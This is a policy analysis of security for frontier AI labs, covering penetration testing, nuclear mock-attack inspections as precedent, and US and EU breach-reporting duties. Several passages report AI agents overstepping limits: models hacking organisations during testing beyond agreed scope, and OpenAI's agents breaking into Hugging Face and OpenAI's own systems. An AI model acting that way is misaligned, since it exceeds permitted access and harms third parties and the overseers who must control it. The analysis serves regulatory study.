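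An AI agent is a dangerous penetration tester if it does not stay within the agreed limits. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. People therefore have to supervise the agents closely, which offsets some of the labour the agents save.

Testers also need models as strong as an attacker's. If they can use only public models that block requests for help with hacking, they will underestimate what a state with its own unrestricted model could do. A lab could lend testers its best model, but the lab might then see their plans in its logs. It would be safer for them to use a competitor's model, as Hacktron did.

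For now, AI agents ease the shortage of people who can find flaws and write tools. They do less to ease the shortage of people who know how foreign intelligence services recruit employees or tamper with equipment.

### Why a lab might refuse government testers

The industry accepts that labs need testing. Meserole lists penetration tests and red teams among the basic protections for advanced AI systems. The main reason to add a government team when a lab already hires private testers is that the lab can choose lenient ones, limit what they attack and keep a bad result to itself. But a regulator could address all three problems with a private team, by selecting it and receiving its findings directly.

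A red team's report is as sensitive as an auditor's notes, and a government agency that holds one might be forced to publish it or might leak it. Meserole asks for clear rules on when information that companies voluntarily give to agencies could become public. Congress could exempt test results from public-records laws, and the most sensitive details could stay at the lab. These steps would only reduce the danger, but private testing firms are targets for spies too.

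The objection to using the NSA is stronger. The agency looks for software flaws to use for spying, so a lab might fear that NSA testers would keep quiet about some of the flaws they found. Foreign customers might also wonder whether the testers had left a backdoor. A written duty to report every flaw would help, but outsiders could not easily check that the NSA had obeyed it. It would be better for CISA or a private firm to enter the lab's systems and for the NSA to advise on how a state attacker would behave.

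Testing can also cause damage. An accident might interrupt an expensive training run, and even friendly testers can create a weakness, as when CISA got into the infrastructure organisation through something earlier testers had left behind. These risks are reasons to use decoys, to give someone at the lab the power to stop the exercise, and to check afterwards that the testers have removed everything they added. Banks accept similar risks when they test the systems that move their customers' money.

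The hardest objection to answer is that punishing labs for failing voluntary penetration tests would discourage the labs that most need testing. A lab that volunteers for a demanding test and fails gives the regulator evidence against itself, while a careless competitor that refuses keeps a clean record. The regulator could instead make the tests compulsory for every frontier lab and fine a lab only if it failed to repair serious weaknesses by an agreed date. A second team would have to check the repairs.

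## Mock attacks on nuclear plants as a precedent

The US government has staged mock armed attacks on nuclear power plants since 1991. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these force-on-force inspections. They are the closest American precedent for requiring AI labs to undergo realistic mock attacks, because a plant cannot refuse the inspection and the NRC can shut it down over serious security failures.

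Since 2005, the U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* section has required the NRC to test at least every three years whether a plant's private guards can defend it. The law also requires the NRC to deal with conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a plant faced a test only about once every eight years.

### The attacker a plant must defeat

The NRC sets out the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics in a document called the design basis threat. A plant must be able to defeat attackers of that strength, but isn't required to defeat stronger ones. The details are secret, but the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying group, gives an outline in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*: a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives tries to fight its way in. The Congressional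 Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* adds that since 2007 the attackers may split into several teams and enter at several points.

A regulation from 1967 excuses plants from designing defences against attacks by foreign governments, which it treats as the nation's responsibility.

### From planning visit to result

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how the inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors first visited the plant to count its defenders, learn their positions and play through attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weak points, with help from active-duty special operations troops. The plant's guards did not see these scenarios.

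In the exercise, the mock attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons. A second team of guards stays out of the exercise and protects the plant against real attackers.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved defence plan successfully | 30 |
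| Marginal | The guards saved the target set, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it first | 1 |
| Indeterminate | Something abnormal, such as a failure in running the exercise, distorted the result | 0 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the plan | 2 |

After a failure, the plant adds temporary protection where necessary while it works on a permanent repair. The NRC also issues a finding, graded by colour from green (the mildest) to red. Every ineffective exercise between 2018 and 2025 led to a green finding, which requires no further NRC action once the plant has fixed the problem. In the earlier model of fines, this corresponds to an informative signal with only a small penalty attached.

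### What the results show

Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested by 1998 (47%) failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, and has criticised the NRC's security rules for decades.

From 2018 to 2025 the NRC judged only eight exercises ineffective, and never more than two in a year. It held 19 of these inspections in 2021 and 18 in 2025. If those years were typical, about 6% of inspections included a failure. Lyman puts the recent figure at 5–10% of plants a year and agrees that security has improved significantly, which is persuasive because he is a determined critic. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because the NRC has since changed both the assumed attacker and the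 inspections.

The results are weaker evidence about any one plant. A plant that would lose a fifth of all such attacks would still win both exercises in an inspection 64% of the time.

Operators also learn the date of a mock attack weeks in advance, partly because they need two teams of guards and must make sure nobody shoots at the mock attackers. They can use that time to rehearse and repair equipment. Nearly half of the plants tested before 2001 failed even though, by Lyman's account, their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Failing despite the warning is strong evidence of a problem. Guards who pass may still do much worse on an ordinary night, when they have not prepared for an attack.

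Routine inspections can check security on some ordinary nights, but counts of their findings are also hard to interpret. The NRC made 64 security findings in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024. A government shutdown paused inspections for six weeks, but this can't explain the whole fall, because findings per inspection also dropped from about 0.7 to 0.4. Plants may have improved, but the NRC also told inspectors in June to check only the minimum number of items unless they saw a reason to do more, which would usually lead to fewer findings.

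Cybersecurity, the kind of security that matters most to AI labs, accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, while the mock attacks produced five. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants' cybersecurity programmes mature, but the industry had these problems even after decades of compulsory security inspections.

### When the guards' employer supplied the attackers

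In 2004 the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut, a security company, to provide the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so a win by its attackers at one of those plants could embarrass its own guards and perhaps lose the company a contract.

The NRC answered that it kept the attackers separate from the guards and controlled the exercises itself. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, special operations troops also evaluate the attackers' performance independently. These evaluators would probably notice an attacker who made no effort, but a slightly slow or unimaginative attack is harder to recognise.

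There was already evidence of cheating elsewhere. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a test in 2003. Wackenhut guarded that plant too. The NRC does not oversee Y-12, so the case is not direct evidence about the NRC's own tests, but it shows that a leak can easily make a realistic exercise worthless.

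### Danger or affordability

Critics have long suspected that the design basis threat reflects what plants can afford to defend against. In 2006 GAO examined how the NRC had revised it after 2001. The number of attackers generally matched what the NRC's threat analysts had recommended, but the NRC's staff changed some other recommendations, including some about weapons, after the industry objected. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO concluded that the process at least created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the threat. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because they can't see the intelligence or the full threat.

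The same dispute has returned over how much of the threat each exercise should include. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff planned to evaluate an industry-written scoring method that would cap how many capabilities the attacker has in a scenario. They argued that this would keep exercises challenging but reasonable for a private guard force and focus them on the most likely attacks. They acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat.

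Some limit on the mock attackers' strength is sensible, because a test that every plant failed would not distinguish good guards from bad ones. But limiting what private guards must defeat does not make stronger attackers any less likely, so the government has to decide who will deal with them.

In June 2026 the NRC also proposed looser security rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would remove the fixed minimum of ten armed responders and let a plant rely entirely on the police or other outside forces if the commissioners approved. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one annually. The NRC estimated that the whole package, which also changes drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounted future savings.

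Lyman, quoted in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), said the clear objective was to save reactor owners money. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied in effect that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The savings alone don't show who is right, because a plant may be able to replace some guards with better sensors and barriers. Mock attacks would be a good way to test whether the replacements worked, but the NRC is also giving up much of its control over the mock attacks.

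### Letting operators run the tests

The industry has wanted to run the tests itself since the late 1990s. The NRC cancelled its programme in 1998 after the early failures, then restored it when staff took their objections to the press. Operators proposed to stage their own mock attacks while the NRC watched. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests, dismissed this as rubber-stamping "whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was still on course to agree until the September 2001 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular.

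On 2 April 2026 the commissioners revived the idea. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) sets out the new schedule:

- Until the end of 2025, the NRC normally ran two mock attacks at each plant every three years.
- In the 2026–2028 cycle, it runs one and inspects another that the operator runs.
- After that cycle, it will only observe a single exercise run by the operator.

The NRC's staff had recommended keeping two exercises under the agency's control, because a single exercise might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. Operators may also write the scenarios during the current cycle, but the NRC still chooses the targets, routes and attackers' capabilities, and must approve the finished scenarios.

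Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argues for the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that involving operators would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better than the NRC does. The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and losing an exercise will no longer count as a finding in itself. Groom expects both sides to learn more when they worry less about who won. The industry also argues that the new approach will direct attention to improving defences.

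These are good reasons to consult operators but weaker reasons to put them in charge, because the people who know a plant's worst weakness also have the most to lose if the mock attackers use it. Polluting plants in Gujarat got flattering reports from the auditors they chose and paid. An NRC observer at a mock attack sees much more than a regulator reading an auditor's report, but can't see how the guards would have handled an attack the operator left out.

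Dropping the labels would also leave the public with no simple way to tell if failures climbed back towards the level of the 1990s. The staff noted that the annual report to Congress would have to change because the NRC would no longer make formal judgements of outcomes.

Lyman also considers the change legally dubious. The 2005 law requires the NRC to "conduct" the evaluations and to mitigate conflicts of interest, but lets the NRC decide what mitigation is necessary. A court could reasonably ask whether watching an operator test itself is enough.

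### What AI labs could borrow

Mitch and colleagues group nuclear security with rules meant to prevent catastrophes that would harm the public more than the company responsible. Theft of a dangerous AI model fits that description. A lab regulator could copy the compulsory schedule and make an operating licence conditional on fixing the weaknesses testers find, though AI labs currently have no such licence.

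The most useful feature to copy would be the design basis threat, an official definition of the attacker. RAND's security levels name classes of attacker but do not specify a test. A design basis threat for labs might give the attackers 20 skilled people, a year, two unknown flaws in common software and the help of one recruited engineer. These numbers are invented. If the parties agreed on a set beforehand, a lab could not dismiss a defeat as unfair, and nobody could mistake a successful defence for proof that the lab could stop every possible spy.

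Labs have no agreed threat of this kind. *Security* (2025), a talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, describes a cross-industry group of about 40 people who want to enable American labs to reach SL5 within three years. Their work could help show which defences are feasible. A regulator would still need intelligence agencies to assess what attackers can do, and would have to keep that assessment separate from what the labs say they can afford. If the regulator set the threat at the level of a determined state, every lab would probably fail today, so it might need to require labs to defend against a weaker threat immediately and against a stronger one by a deadline.

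Mock attacks on AI labs would also be harder to score. Mock attackers at a power plant must get past guards and reach particular equipment, so observers can see whether they succeeded. The closer comparison is with the two American fuel facilities that hold highly enriched uranium, where the NRC also tests defences against theft. But stolen uranium leaves a shortage that careful accounting can reveal, while copying model weights leaves the original in place. A test at a lab should therefore record whether the defenders noticed the copying as well as whether the testers got the file.

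Digital attacks also change faster than armed ones. Testing every three years may be tolerable for physical defenses, but Hacktron's researchers gained a working tool overnight when a better AI model came out. A lab's test could be out of date within months, so the regulator would have to update the assumed threat and repeat at least part of the test after major advances in AI hacking.

Some of the nuclear industry's problems would be easier to avoid at an AI lab. Digital tests don't involve guns, so most defenders don't need to be warned. Testers can also actually copy a decoy file, whereas nuclear inspectors have to simulate explosions and gunfire and then argue about whether the simulation was fair.

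The largest difference is the 1967 exemption, which frees nuclear plants from having to defend against attacks by foreign governments, the attackers that matter most for AI labs. A rule requiring labs to withstand such attacks would hold private companies to a standard that the United States has not set for its nuclear plants.

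## Breach reporting duties and the 2023 OpenAI breach

A real break-in tests a lab's defences, but the lab usually finds out first and can keep the result to itself unless a law requires it to tell somebody. Since 2022, lawmakers and regulators in the United States and Europe have written several reporting duties that apply to AI labs or might soon do so. The 2023 theft of secrets from OpenAI is a good case for examining these duties because the company chose not to report it.

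### What OpenAI did in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. They said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, and they also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the newspaper, this was because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security, believing the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

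The first reason closely follows ordinary American breach law. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost, but a company that loses only its own secrets normally doesn't have to notify anyone. The second reason is weaker, because intelligence services sometimes work through people who look like independent criminals. OpenAI relied on its own guess about who the hacker was instead of asking the FBI, which was better placed to find out.

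Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on the safety of future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and accused him of leaking information. In a podcast interview that June, he said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had formally warned him for sending the memo to directors and cited the memo when it dismissed him.

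OpenAI told the newspaper that Aschenbrenner's concerns about security "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined. He said in the interview that a major security incident had prompted him to take the memo to directors. If OpenAI's dates are right, he may have meant a different incident.

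The public record does not settle why OpenAI dismissed him. The breach itself is less contested, since OpenAI confirmed that it happened and that the company had informed the board. Outsiders learned of it about 15 months after the staff did, and only because insiders talked to a reporter.

### The duties in December 2026

The table compares the main reporting duties that apply to AI labs or may soon do so.

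| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Penalty for not reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Access to weights that results in death or injury, and some other serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
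| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a suitable authority in urgent cases | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including unauthorised access to its weights | 5 days | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None in the code, but fines under the AI Act | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
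| US securities rule | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material | The public | Depends on the case | Took effect December 2023 |
| CIRCIA, the federal infrastructure law | Cyber incidents that meet a threshold in the final rule | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Subpoena, then court action | Final rule pending |

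#### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". Accessing, copying or changing a model's weights without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of conduct by a model. The remaining cases are injuries from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

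If a lab discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, it would have no duty to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt. Before that, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour deadline for emergencies would not apply either. The duty would therefore start after the time when a warning would have been most useful. Even if the thief later used the model to attack a hospital, the lab might never learn that its model was involved.

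Some limit on reporting makes sense. "Unauthorised access" could include an engineer who opened a file with a permission that should have expired, and a state office would learn little from hundreds of such reports. But California could have excluded trivial cases without making reports depend on an injury, for example by requiring them only when someone outside the company gained access or when a copy left its systems.

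New York's definition was wider at first. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of those amendments, repeals the earlier version and adopts California's definition, including its injury requirement.

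New York sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from when the developer "discovers" the incident, which gives a lab more room to argue that it was still investigating. New York's new office can also consider additional reporting requirements. It might use this power to ask about thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, though a lab could challenge a rule that went beyond the act's definition.

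Both states allow fines only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

#### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to meet this requirement by sending an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They agree to report even if they only reasonably suspect that the model's involvement led to the breach.

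The code explicitly includes the "exfiltration" of weights, which it defines broadly as an unauthorised actor's access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets of a model from their secure storage". A lab that discovered a theft in which nobody was hurt would have to report it to the EU within five days, but would not have to report it to California.

The code does not define "associated assets", which might mean only the files needed to run a model or might also include the code that trained it. Its reporting provision applies when the model's "involvement" led to a breach, wording that fits an attack by a model better than the theft of a model's files. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, points out that the code is voluntary and does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so providers have some leeway.

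Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though the AI Act still binds it. The Act allows fines on these providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start imposing them. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

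#### Companies that sell shares to the public

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule in 2023 that requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay. If the incident is material, the company then has four business days to file a public notice. The attorney general can postpone the notice if it would endanger national security or public safety.

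This rule is broad because it applies regardless of what the intruder took. The theft of research secrets could be material, and so could an intrusion that stopped a training run. But the test is whether the incident matters to investors, and a theft by a state could endanger the public without costing the lab much revenue. Google's parent company could also reasonably judge a theft too small to affect its shareholders, even if the same theft would ruin a smaller lab. OpenAI was privately held in 2023, so the rule would not have applied to it.

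#### The federal law that is still waiting

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, in 2022. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious incidents to CISA, but the duty begins only when CISA completes a rule defining who must report what. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October. CISA had missed its legal deadline by more than a year. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, although other organisations can do so voluntarily and ask CISA to protect the information from disclosure.

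CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered most larger companies in the critical sectors, and it counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, so a large lab would probably have had to report a theft of model weights and perhaps of research secrets. But many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope, and the final text could leave labs out.

A separate federal rule for government contractors was also close to completion in October. Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that it would give contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving sensitive unclassified information. Like CMMC, it protects the government's information, so a lab could lose its own weights without having to report the breach under this rule.

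#### Whether federal law has displaced the states

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws, but neither of its main 2026 drafts had become law by early December. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

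The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override state laws before a federal replacement works. The warning is worth taking seriously because, four years after CIRCIA passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. California's reporting duty is narrow, but labs can already tell what it requires of them.

The institute's comments concern a proposal that OpenAI published in June 2026, which would require labs to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. Anthropic's legislative proposal treats unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident. Both companies have thus supported a wider duty than either state wrote. But OpenAI's wording refers to incidents "involving deployed models", so Congress would need to make clear that the duty also covers unreleased models, which are often a lab's most capable.

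### Which duty would have caught the OpenAI breach

All three kinds of loss in the next table can be serious. Stolen research secrets might help a competitor or a foreign state train its own model, and an intruder who takes nothing may still leave a way to get back in.

| Duty | Theft of weights | Theft of research secrets | Intrusion without theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Only after it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | No | Only if the intruder reached the weights and somebody was hurt |
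| EU code | Yes | Only if they count as a model's "associated assets" | Yes if the intruder reached the weights, otherwise unclear |
| US securities rule | If material | If material | If material |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Probably | Possibly | If the disruption or other effect was substantial |

The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 took descriptions of its technology from a staff forum. The breach would not trigger either state law, because the hacker did not reach any model weights and nobody was hurt. Under the EU code, OpenAI could argue, probably correctly, that forum messages are not assets in a model's secure storage. The securities rule would have applied only if OpenAI had been a public company and had judged the loss material. That judgment seems unlikely, given how its executives reasoned at the time.

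CIRCIA is the rule most likely to cover such a breach, since the 2024 proposal applied to a loss of confidentiality regardless of whose information it was. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that a hacker reading one forum was not a "substantial" loss. If the same breach happened in December 2026, the company could probably stay silent again without breaking any of these rules.

Whether this is a serious gap depends on how valuable the secrets were. Details from a forum may be incomplete and go out of date within months, whereas stolen model weights can be used immediately. But the breach was also evidence about OpenAI's defences. A regulator that had heard of it in April 2023 could have asked how the hacker got in, how long the company took to notice and whether the same route led anywhere more sensitive.

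### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Labs' security failures became public much faster in 2026, mostly because outsiders already knew about them.

When contractors used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic detected the access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter's analysis of labs' security, dates their first access to the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to selected organisations. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip about two weeks later. A reporting deadline that runs from the lab's discovery of an incident could not have shortened those two weeks. The state laws would not have applied anyway, because the contractors never reached the weights.

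Anthropic had two accidental exposures the month before. A misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview earlier than the company intended, and later in March it mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic could not have kept the second mistake secret, since anyone could download the code. The company attributed it to human error in packaging a release and said it was not a security breach. That is reasonable, since nobody broke in, but a reporting law limited to intrusions would not cover a lab that published its own secrets by accident.

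OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In this case the victim was another company, which had its own evidence and reasons to speak. In August, METR published an independent investigation that described the agents' behavior in far more detail than a short incident notice would. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had earlier broken into OpenAI's own systems, which outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves. California later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

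The EU code fits this incident better than it fits theft, because a model's involvement led directly to a cyberattack. A signatory would have five days to report it. Under California's law, OpenAI might have had to report the agents' behaviour if they had deceived the company to get around its controls, but not the break-in alone. The public might not know whether OpenAI had filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

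These cases don't show that labs have become much more open, because outsiders had evidence of each one. A tipster knew about the Mythos access, anyone could see the source code, and the Hugging Face case involved another company's property. In the 2023 breach, no outsider except the hacker is known to have had any evidence. A successful theft by an intelligence service would be more like the 2023 breach, because the thief would have strong reason to stay quiet.

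### What disclosure laws have changed

Researchers have mostly studied the older state laws on personal data. States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti did this using identity theft reports made to the US consumer protection agency from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average.

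That effect is modest, and some of it may come from customers rather than companies. A person who hears that a shop has lost their details can cancel a card or watch their bank account, which prevents fraud even if the shop's security stays the same. Nobody can cancel a stolen AI model, but a warning could still help people outside the lab. Software makers might hurry to fix flaws that the model is good at finding, and intelligence agencies might look for the stolen copy.

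Some evidence suggests that companies take more care when they must disclose breaches. In *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, Ashraf and Sunder found that shareholders' risk fell after US states adopted breach disclosure laws, and they linked this to steps managers took to reduce the danger of a breach. These are ordinary companies that hold customer data, and criminals are usually behind their breaches. The results make it plausible that a reporting duty would lead a lab to take more care, but they don't show that the extra care would stop an attack by a government.

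Companies also hide breaches. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that public companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. The study could not include attacks that stayed hidden. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack, but by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld one came out. The paper's explanation is that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, though investors may have been punishing the concealment. If labs behave similarly, the incidents they volunteer will be milder than the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

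### How penalties can discourage reporting

Suppose a lab discovers a theft. Reporting it would cost the lab *R* in lost business, investigations and lawsuits. If the lab stays silent, there is a chance *q* that the story gets out anyway, in which case the lab suffers the same loss and also pays a fine *F* for not reporting. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

*R* ≤ *q* × (*R* + *F*)

which means the fine must be at least *R* × (1 − *q*) / *q*. With an invented cost of $50 million and a 10% chance of exposure, the fine would have to be $450 million. California's $1 million maximum would be enough only if reporting cost the lab less than about $111,000. The EU's limit of $600 million for a lab with $20 billion in revenue would be enough, if the lab expected the Commission to use it in full.

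Keeping reports confidential can encourage labs to report more than a large fine would. If a confidential report cost the lab only $1 million, a lab facing a 10% risk of losing $50 million by staying silent would prefer to report even without a fine. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and both plan to publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027 and 2028. This makes sense if the aim is to warn the government, but it is much less useful to customers and researchers, who will find it hard to learn anything about a particular lab from those summaries.

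Fines for failing to report can also backfire. Laube and Böhme, in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a regulator that audits companies and punishes those with unreported breaches. The audits can find a breach but cannot determine whether the company concealed it or never knew about it. Punishing every unreported breach is unfair to companies that looked carefully and missed something, but excusing ignorance rewards companies that did not look. In the model, even with optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, it may be hard to find a level of punishment that leaves society better off.

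AI labs have the same temptation. A lab that does not monitor access to its weights will rarely discover a theft, and California's 15-day reporting period doesn't begin until it does. New York's "reasonable belief" test is a little better because a lab can't ignore clear evidence it already has, but it doesn't require the lab to look for more. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a separate requirement to keep and monitor logs, which an auditor can check whether or not there has been a breach.

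Fines for the breach itself discourage reporting more directly. A company that expects its report to become the main evidence against it has good reason to call the incident something else. In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and said nothing publicly for a year, even though state laws already required it to notify many of the drivers.

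Aviation has a well-tried way to encourage reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. CIRCIA similarly restricts the use of a company's report in enforcement against it. But if a company does not report and CISA has to subpoena it, the government can use what it learns to prosecute or regulate that company.

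The objection to such protection is that a careless lab could escape the consequences of a theft by reporting it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by protecting the report but not the conduct behind it. A regulator could then still fine the lab for leaving a known flaw unrepaired for six months, if it proved this from audits or the lab's own records. This would take more work than quoting the report, but the protection would make labs far more likely to report.

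## Intrusions that nobody detects

Even an honest lab can report only the breaches it notices. The rate of reported breaches equals the rate of breaches multiplied by the share that somebody detects and the share of detected breaches that the lab reports. Better security makes breaches less frequent but detection more likely, so the number of reports can go up or down when a lab improves.

### Why a careful lab may report more thefts

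Suppose the invented lab from the discussion of fines detects 15% of thefts with low effort and 80% with high effort, and reports every theft it detects.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a theft | 10% | 4% |
| Share of thefts detected | 15% | 80% |
| Share of detected thefts reported | 100% | 100% |
| Yearly chance of a reported theft | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Yearly chance of an undetected theft | 8.5% | 0.8% |

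A careful lab is less than half as likely to suffer a theft but more than twice as likely to report one. A regulator that initially thought a lab equally likely to be careful or careless should be 68% sure that it is careful after receiving a report. A year without a report would barely change the regulator's estimate, because 98.5% of careless labs and 96.8% of careful ones would report nothing.

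A fine of $2.33 billion per theft was enough to make high effort worthwhile when every theft was discovered. If the regulator can fine only reported thefts, a careless lab pays an average of $35 million a year and a careful one $75 million, so the fine makes high effort $40 million a year more expensive. It also gives a careful lab a reason to cut back its monitoring, because each drop of 10 percentage points in its detection rate would save it about $9 million a year.

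If a careless lab detected 40% of thefts, its yearly chance of reporting one would be 4%, higher than the careful lab's 3.2%, and more reports would correctly indicate worse security. But a regulator can't tell from the number of reports whether this is the case, because the count excludes undetected thefts.

Some evidence suggests that companies avoid looking for intruders. Techdirt's *Salt Typhoon Hack Keeps Getting Worse* quotes a news report saying that outside lawyers told security staff at two large American telecom companies not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. Techdirt attributes this to fear of liability and of government oversight. The story rests on one unnamed source, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

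### What dwell time leaves out

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a Google-owned consultancy, puts the median at 14 days for the attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hackers a hidden way back into a network, lasted an average of 393 days.

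Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) takes the rise in self-detection from 43% to 52% as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their own networks.

But dwell time can be measured only after somebody finds the intrusion, and Mandiant can investigate only attacks that somebody knows about. Nobody knows how many intrusions stay hidden. If one intrusion stayed hidden for every one that Mandiant investigated, victims would have detected 26% of the total, not 52%.

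Better detection can make dwell time look worse. Suppose hackers break into ten companies. Five find the intruders after 10 days and the other five never do, so the average reported dwell time is 10 days. If two of the other companies then improve their monitoring and find their intruders after 400 days, the average rises to about 121 days.

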